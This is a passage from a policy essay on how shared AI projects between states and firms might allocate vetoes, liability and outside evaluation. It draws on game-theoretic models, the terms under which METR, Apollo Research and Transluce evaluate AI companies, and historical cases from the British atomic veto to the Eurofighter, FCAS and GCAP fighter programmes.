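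Victims may find it easiest to sue Firm C in a national court. C could then pay for decisions the states made, or go bankrupt before compensating everyone.

### Giving someone the duty to answer

One remedy is to put a single named person in charge of releases. The public would know whom to question, and the person could not blame a committee. But the partners would lose the protection of their vetoes, and the experiment on delegation suggests they might use the person as a scapegoat. The arrangement works only if the named person has real authority to refuse a release.

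Partners can share authority and still show what part each played in a decision by recording their votes and giving written reasons. The UN General Assembly adopted a similar measure for Security Council vetoes in April 2022. It now meets within ten working days of any veto to debate it, and invites the state that cast the veto to speak first. That state has a chance to explain its decision, but the Assembly cannot overturn vetoes, and permanent members have continued to cast them.

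Publishing everything can make discussion worse. In 1993, the US Federal Reserve decided to release transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. An AI project could publish votes and reasons promptly but keep the preceding technical discussion confidential for several years. It would still need to give the record to investigators after an accident.

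A project can also match liability to control, so that the partners with the most control pay the most. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, states that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes, and a state that provides the launch site counts as a participant. These states can agree among themselves how to share the cost, but their agreement doesn't reduce what the injured state can claim. Under a similar rule for AI projects, A would be liable for a model running in its data centres even if it had left the decision to C.

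However, making veto holders liable for releases but not for refusals would make them too cautious. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $300 million in damage, and its average benefit is $120 million. Releasing it is worth $90 million on average. If B must pay a third of any damage but receives only $6 million of the benefit, it expects to lose $4 million and refuses. The partners could correct this by giving B a larger share of the benefit. Making B liable for unreasonable refusals would be harder, because a court would have to estimate the value of a model that nobody had used.

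### Evaluators who can publish

A project's own account of its decisions may leave out anything embarrassing. Outside evaluators can give another account, as long as the project can't stop them from publishing it.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require the six METR employees to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

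On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the review was public, Anthropic could not keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public.

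METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

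So readers know that evidence is missing but must trust METR's reading of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop from judgements that outsiders cannot examine. This argument is strong where experts disagree about what the evidence means, as they do here. But publishing all the evidence could help competitors catch up or someone misuse the technology.

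In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for two of these assessors with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether redactions took place and whether findings depended on them |
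| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Another term, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lets Apollo publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one employee, but it also lets the company decide whether some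 inside testimony becomes public.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most, because a developer can use a powerful model in its own research long before releasing it, and the public has no other way to examine it during that time. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has some authority, but it is part of the same organisation. A joint project could send the unredacted report to every partner government.

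OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access during the six-week pilot. Sam Altman had promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

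A company can avoid a bad report by refusing evaluators access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Being paid by the company also makes an evaluator dependent on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is not accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot.

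The founding agreement of a shared project could guarantee evaluators access and funding for several years and let an outsider rule quickly on disputed redactions. The evaluators would still only supply information, and a partner, court or regulator would have to act on it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for its models' safety.

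### Several vetoes as several watchers

Shared authority may also improve accountability, because each veto holder has a reason to inspect the model and the standing to demand answers. If A and B both have vetoes, each country's parliament can question its own ministers about the same release. A partner that disagrees with the others can reveal what a single owner might have hidden.

A veto holder who checks bears the cost, but everyone benefits. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation. Suppose a thorough check costs $1 million, one check is enough, and each veto holder loses $4 million if nobody checks. If they all follow the same strategy in equilibrium, the chances of checking are as follows.

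| Veto holders | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% |

In this model, adding potential watchers makes it more likely that nobody watches. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, contrary to the theory. Extra veto holders may therefore add some scrutiny, though less than their number suggests.

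The partners can make accountability clearer by dividing the work. They could require B to report on biological risks and A on hacking before every vote, with each publishing its findings under its own name. If a check was missing, the other partners would know who was responsible for it.

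## Whether vetoes hold an alliance together

Dividing the safety checks among the partners works only while they all stay in the project. A partner stays only if membership is worth at least as much to it as its outside option, which is what it would get by leaving or acting alone. Economists call this condition a participation constraint. A veto can make membership attractive to one partner and unattractive to another.

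### When both partners stay

Suppose State A, working alone, could build AI worth 60 to it, and State B, working alone, could build AI worth 20 to it. Together they would produce 100 if A made all the decisions, but only 90 if each had a veto, because delays and compromises would reduce the value.

Suppose A, once in control, would keep 85 and leave B with 15. B can get 20 alone, so it refuses to join, and A gets only the 60 it can make alone. If both have vetoes, A cannot impose those terms. The project then produces 90, which is 10 more than they would make separately. Splitting that gain evenly gives A 65 and B 25, so both stay. The vetoes reduce the project's value from 100 to 90, but B would not join without them.

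Now suppose A's research improves until A could make 75 alone. The two outside options then add up to 95, more than the 90 the project produces with mutual vetoes, so no division of the 90 would keep both partners. The project would still produce 100 under A's control, so A can save it by promising B at least 20, if B believes the promise.

| What A could get alone | Both have vetoes | A decides, and B trusts its promise |
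|---|---|---|
| 60 | Both stay, with 65 and 25 | Both stay, with 70 and 30 |
| 75 | A leaves | Both stay, with 77.5 and 22.5 |
| 85 | A leaves | A leaves |

A trusted promise is better for both partners than a veto, even in the first row. But B has good reason to doubt A's promise. If B closes its own AI programme after joining, its outside option might fall from 20 to 10. A could then cut B's share to 12, and B would still do better by staying. B could protect itself by insisting on payment in advance, keeping hold of something A needs, or keeping its own programme running, which is expensive.

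### Unanimity without a court

A partner that wants to stay may still refuse to carry out a decision it voted against. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) ask which voting rules governments would follow if no court could force them to. In their model, governments vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if all of them take part. Each government knows privately whether it would gain or lose from an action. If one refuses to take part after losing a vote, cooperation ends for good.

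Suppose each of three partners gains 6 from a joint action it supports and loses 6 from one it opposes. Each has a 60% chance of supporting any given proposal, independently of the others. If any two can approve a proposal, each partner gains 2.16 per decision on average. Under unanimity, each gains only 1.30, because the partners act less often. If a court could enforce the votes, they would choose the 2-of-3 rule.

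Without a court, a partner that loses a vote can save itself 6 by refusing to take part, but it gives up the gains from all later decisions. Its choice depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next decision matters compared with this one. Governments have a low δ if they are impatient, expect to lose office soon or rarely have anything to decide together. An outvoted partner complies if

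loss from complying ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average gain per decision.

With a loss of 6 and an average gain of 2.16, δ must be at least 0.74. The table also includes a rule under which one partner decides everything.

| Who must agree | Average gain per decision | Lowest δ at which partners comply |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | 2.16 each | 0.74 |
| All three | 1.30 each | Any |
| One particular partner | 0.72 for each of the others | 0.89 |

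Maggi and Morelli's main result is that majority voting is best when δ is above a critical level, and unanimity is best below it. Unanimity always works because no partner has to do anything it voted against. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help. With ten partners, raising the requirement from six votes to nine still allows one partner to be outvoted. That partner might refuse to comply, since it would lose just as much by complying as it would under the lower requirement.

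The last row shows that members can join under a rule and later disobey the decisions made under it. The two partners without a say would join, because 0.72 is better than nothing, but they have so little to lose that they disobey sooner than under a majority rule. For example, if State A controls an AI project, State B might join for access to the models and later break its promise not to train large models of its own.

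The model also supports using different rules for different questions. If a rare issue doubles the stakes, so that an outvoted partner loses 12, compliance requires a δ of about 0.85. Partners with a δ between 0.74 and 0.85 should therefore decide such issues unanimously and routine ones by majority. Partners that usually agree can use majority voting more easily, because cooperation is worth more to them. Paying the losers of a vote also helps, unless δ is so low that the winners would refuse to pay.

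Maggi and Morelli also predict that an organisation may switch from unanimity to majority voting as it grows, but never back. They say it is hard to think of a counterexample, though the European Economic Community came close to being one. France boycotted its meetings from July 1965, partly because majority voting was about to extend to more areas. France returned in January 1966, after the members agreed to seek unanimity whenever a country's very important interests were at stake.

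Some of the model's assumptions fit AI projects poorly. It relies on the threat that one refusal ends all cooperation, but the other partners would be tempted to forgive a refusal. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender instead, but partners can hardly expel the state that hosts their data centres. The model also assumes that members are identical before each issue comes up. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) studies unequal members and finds that, for a wide range of discount factors, the best arrangement gives votes to only some of them.

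The most important assumption is that every partner must take part. This is reasonable for a training run that needs A's data centres, B's equipment and C's researchers. But a single partner with a copy of the weights can publish them whatever the voting rule, because unanimity only protects partners from having to act against their will.

### The threat to act alone

A member's ability to act without the others can weaken their vetoes, even if it never does so. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) models a superpower that bargains with other veto holders but could also act outside the Security Council, by itself or with an ally. This option helps the superpower reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not the agreement it likes best.

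The dispute over testing works in a similar way. When all three partners have vetoes and the default is 12 months of testing, State B can propose and get its preferred eight months, although Firm C wants only one month.

Suppose C also has the weights and could launch the model alone after one month. It would lose the use of A's data centres, which is as bad for C as two extra months of testing. C will now reject any test longer than three months, so B has to offer three. B still has its veto and writes the proposal, but it loses five months of testing, while C gets a longer test than it wanted.

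But B may not believe the threat. If B insists on eight months and C was serious, C launches alone after one month, even though both would have preferred to agree on two. Voeten finds that doubts about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to this kind of outcome.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder described an older version of the problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A state in an alliance fears abandonment, in which its ally leaves or fails to help when it matters. It also fears entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly gives its ally less reason to leave but more confidence to take risks, while a state that keeps its distance may be left alone in a crisis.

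With a veto over the use of a shared weapon or AI model, B can commit itself fully to the project and still refuse to let A use the weapon or model in a war that B opposes. But the dilemma returns once B uses the veto, because A may decide that it would be better off without B. How freely B can use its veto depends on how much A needs B. Snyder likewise expected the more dependent ally to have more reason to fear abandonment.

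### The British veto over the atomic bomb

Britain had such a veto over American nuclear weapons from 1943 to 1948. In 1941, British scientists were ahead in atomic bomb research, and the British government responded coolly when President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. The American project then grew quickly. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Winston Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset". By early 1943 the Americans were withholding information, and Britain could not afford to build a bomb alone during the war.

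Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide its share of the postwar industrial benefits. Many of Britain's best nuclear scientists then moved to the American project.

On 4 July 1945, at a meeting of the joint British-American committee in Washington, Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill had approved it without serious debate. Because both governments wanted to use the bomb, the episode can't show whether the United States would have accepted a refusal.

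Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed in September 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which someone had misfiled. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any country. Britain still had a veto over the use of American bombs but could no longer learn how to make them. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb of their own, and Britain tested its first one in 1952.

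When leading senators learned of the veto in 1947, they were appalled and demanded its removal. Britain gave it up in January 1948 in return for some technical information and freedom to develop nuclear power commercially. The United States also needed uranium from the Belgian Congo, half of which had been going to Britain, and it obtained all the ore mined there in 1948 and 1949. Britain's share of the ore probably gave it more bargaining power than its veto did.

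In terms of the worked example, the American outside option had risen until the United States no longer needed a partner. But the veto did not cause the break of 1946. Most members of Congress had never heard of it, and they were worried about secrecy after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The veto caused friction only later, and removing it did not restore full cooperation. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

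Britain's risk of entrapment grew soon after it gave up the veto. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, American bombers arrived at British bases, which made Britain a likely target in a nuclear war. In January 1952 President Truman and Churchill confirmed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". Britain now had some control over the use of the bases because they were on its territory, as it later did over the dual-key Thor missiles.

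### German parts in British sales

Germany used its veto over exports of the Eurofighter Typhoon for years. It builds the aircraft with Britain, Italy and Spain, and German companies supply about a third of the parts. Those parts need German export licences, so Germany can block a sale that Britain has negotiated.

In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a preliminary agreement with Britain to buy 48 Eurofighters. Germans were already uneasy about the Saudi role in the war in Yemen, and after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Germany stopped approving arms exports to the kingdom. Early in 2019 Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, warned his German counterpart that the ban was harming the British and European defence industries, but Germany kept blocking the sale.

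Germany dropped its objection to the Saudi sale in January 2024. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, pointed out that Saudi Arabia had shot down missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at Israel. By then Saudi Arabia had reportedly asked France to price 54 Rafale fighters. Germany also held up a British sale to Turkey until July 2025, and Britain signed a contract to sell Turkey 20 aircraft that October.

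Britain stayed in the Eurofighter programme. Replacing the German parts would have taken years, and Britain's own air force relied on the aircraft. The veto kept German parts out of new Saudi aircraft for more than five years, as many Germans wanted. A partner in an AI project might accept similar losses to keep the joint model away from a government it distrusted.

The damage may appear in later projects, when partners can choose again. In 2019 France and Germany agreed that neither would block the other's exports from joint programmes unless its direct interests or national security were at stake. The Saudi dispute is harder to blame for Britain's decision to develop its next fighter without Germany, because Britain announced that aircraft, then called Tempest, in July 2018, three months before Khashoggi's death.

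### The end of the Franco-German fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. They planned a new fighter to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040, with drones and a secure network to connect them. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, puts the cost at €100 billion.

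The French company Dassault was supposed to lead work on the fighter. Its main partner, Airbus, represented two of the three countries, Germany and Spain. Dassault wanted to choose suppliers and settle the design, as a leader normally would, but Airbus insisted on a more equal partnership. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Dassault had formal authority over the fighter but not enough real authority to get it built, since either company could stall the work by refusing to agree.

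In June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron abandoned the joint fighter after months of deadlock. A German official quoted by AFP in *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* said they had concluded that the two companies would not be able to agree on building one. The network is to continue, and Rinke reports that it may keep the FCAS name so that Macron does not have to declare the whole project over.

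France could credibly threaten to build a fighter alone because it had done so before. In 1985 it left the project that became the Eurofighter, after similar disputes over leadership and design, and built the Rafale. Germany's alternatives were weaker. Two days after the announcement, Airbus and seven other companies were preparing to form a consortium called Team Gen 6, as AFP reported in *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. But the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has since ruled out a purely German fighter because he thinks the country's industry could not build one alone.

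The fighter might have failed under any voting rule. France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Merz said Germany needed neither and questioned whether it needed a new crewed fighter at all. Such different requirements make a joint aircraft less valuable even if nobody uses a veto. Letting Dassault decide would have ended the arguments, but Germany might then have paid for a French aircraft it didn't want.

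Pistorius seems to blame the structure, at least partly. The day after the collapse, he said that in hindsight Germany would not organise a joint programme that way again (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*).

### Three equal partners in GCAP

Britain, Italy and Japan agreed in December 2022 to build a fighter together under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The fighter is due to enter service in 2035. The three governments oversee the programme as equals through an international organisation based in Britain, whose first chief executive was Japanese.

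A single company, Edgewing, is responsible for GCAP's design. Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of it. According to Aviation Week's *Edgewing Secures $6B Contract To Advance GCAP Development*, Edgewing received a £4.6 billion contract as prime contractor in July 2026. FCAS had no comparable joint company, so Dassault and Airbus had to settle design disputes as rivals or pass them to their governments.

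Each partner can still stop the programme by not paying. Kington (2026) reports in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* that Britain provided essential money only on the day funding was due to run out. Britain was probably not delaying to bargain, but without the money the other partners would have been just as stuck.

Exports could cause the same trouble as they did for the Eurofighter, since each country licenses the export of its own parts. Japan had long banned almost all sales of lethal weapons. In March 2024 its cabinet agreed to allow exports of the new fighter to other countries that had a defence equipment agreement with Japan and were not at war. The cabinet also had to approve each sale, which left Japan with a veto over exports.

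GCAP's partners have equal power to block each other, as the FCAS companies did, but the programme is moving ahead. The partners may need each other more. Unlike France, none of the three has recently built an advanced fighter alone or needs the aircraft to land on a carrier. GCAP is also only four years old, and FCAS lasted nine years before its fighter project collapsed.

### Whether to let Germany in

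GCAP's partners now have to decide whether to admit Germany. On 8 October 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the idea with Merz. In June, Leonardo's chief executive said a new partner would bring money and expertise, but he warned about timing (Kington, 2026, *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*).

In November the *Financial Times* reported that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and wanted it to be an observer, as Canada has been since July. Italy and Japan reportedly feared delays and a smaller share of the work for their own companies. Linnemann (2026) explains in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* that an observer would have no part in designing or developing the aircraft, which Germany could hardly accept. D'Urso (2026) writes in *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* that Italy denied the report, saying that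 it supported full membership for Germany and that observer status would speed up the process.

Maggi and Morelli's model helps explain why existing members might hesitate. In the earlier illustration, three partners who each support 60% of proposals unanimously approve 22% of them. With a fourth partner, that falls to 13%. The model predicts that organisations that need unanimity will tend to be smaller than those that use majority voting.

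Germany is trying to improve its outside option. A leaked paper from its defence ministry called a fighter built with Sweden and Spain more advantageous and promising than joining GCAP. Linnemann (2026) points out in *Schweden oder Briten* that someone may have leaked the paper to strengthen Germany's position in the talks. The threat is only partly convincing, because a new project with Sweden would not produce an aircraft until the early 2040s.

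On 30 November the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, welcomed Germany's interest, and she and Merz agreed that their defence ministers should meet soon, according to *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026). Pistorius plans to choose a direction by the end of March 2027.

### Do vetoes reassure partners or drive them away?

Some evidence suggests that vetoes reassure partners who fear being ignored. France returned to the European Economic Community's meetings once it had something close to a veto. In GCAP, Italy and Japan accept a common design partly because Britain cannot impose one on them. In the worked example, B would not join without either a veto or a promise it trusted.

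But weaker partners sometimes join without a veto. Eight countries helped pay to develop the American F-35 fighter, although the United States kept control of the programme. In return, they got a more advanced aircraft than most of them could have built, and work for their companies. They also risked being expelled, and in 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defence system. A state that expects a large enough benefit may accept similar terms in an AI project.

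On the other side, FCAS and the senators' reaction in 1947 suggest that vetoes can drive stronger partners away. But the Eurofighter partners stayed together through a five-year block, and the United States cut off nuclear cooperation before most of Congress knew a veto existed. The table compares the four main cases.

| Project | Who could block what | Could the blocked partner go on alone? | Result |
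|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1943–48 | Britain, American use of the bomb | Yes | The US ended cooperation, then the veto |
| Eurofighter exports | Germany, British sales | Not without German parts | Sales stalled, but the programme continued |
| FCAS fighter | Dassault and Airbus, the design | France probably, Germany not easily | Abandoned in June 2026 |
| GCAP | Each government, by withholding money or licences | Not easily | Continuing in December 2026 |

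The partners' outside options explain these results better than the vetoes do. A veto survived only when the other partners needed what its holder supplied. This favours giving vetoes to partners whose contribution is hard to replace. A partner that wants a veto to make up for having little to contribute would find it hardest to keep, even though it needs the protection most.

### What four cases can show

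These cases are counterexamples to sweeping claims about vetoes. The Eurofighter shows that a partner can use its veto for years without breaking up a project, and the Quebec Agreement shows that a written veto may not bind a partner that no longer needs the others. The F-35 shows that partners sometimes join a project without getting a veto.

The four projects in the table cannot show how often vetoes break up alliances. Two of them ended in a break, which even in a random sample would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample is also not random, because these projects are well known largely for their quarrels, while a veto that quietly led to a better compromise would leave little trace.

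The comparison between FCAS and GCAP is also weak evidence about vetoes, because the two programmes differ in requirements, company structure and age. France's departures in 1985 and 2026 involved the same company and some of the same demands, so they hardly count as two separate tests.

A larger study would have to list joint projects, both with and without vetoes, before knowing how they ended, and compare those whose partners had similar outside options. Even then, vetoes could appear to cause break-ups that distrust would have caused anyway, because partners who distrust each other are more likely to insist on vetoes and to split up.

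### If one partner's AI lead grows quickly

The atomic bomb is the case most like an AI project in which one partner is pulling ahead. Britain went from leading to needing American help in about two years, and the United States ended the cooperation three years after the Quebec Agreement. Fighter programmes change much more slowly, so their partners have years to renegotiate before anyone's alternatives to the partnership change much.

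Fast progress threatens a joint project when one partner's work alone improves faster than the joint work. If the value of the joint project and both outside options double, each partner has the same reason to stay as before. But suppose the value of what A could do alone starts at 60 and grows by 10% a month, while the joint project starts at 90 and grows by only 5% because the partners must agree on every step. B's outside option stays at 20. The mutual vetoes then stop being worthwhile in the fifth month, when the outside options add up to 117 and the project is worth 115.

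A fast-growing lead also lowers the discount factor. If A expects to need nobody's help in a year, future cooperation gives it little reason to obey a vote it has lost. Unanimity is then the best rule in Maggi and Morelli's model, but it will not restrain A either if A can train and deploy models alone. Aarne and Petrie's analysis of agreements between rivals leads to a similar worry, that a state far enough ahead may prefer racing to any agreement.

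AI differs from the bomb in ways that could help either side. A partner that leaves with the weights takes a finished product, not just knowledge, so the first to leave may gain more than the United States did in 1946. It may also be able to hide how far ahead it is until it leaves. But the leader may depend on its partners for longer. The United States could look for uranium elsewhere, but nobody has yet found a second source of ASML's most advanced machines. B can use that dependence only while new chips matter more to A than the ones it already has.

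Britain's experience also suggests that a weaker partner should settle terms early, while the leader still needs what it has. Britain's bargaining position was strongest in 1941, when the Americans wanted its knowledge, but it waited. A country with researchers or equipment that are in short supply would do well to bargain for its own copy of the weights or for payment in advance. Good relations are a poor substitute for such terms. The American order of June 2026 made no exception for Britain, even though British testers had helped check the model.
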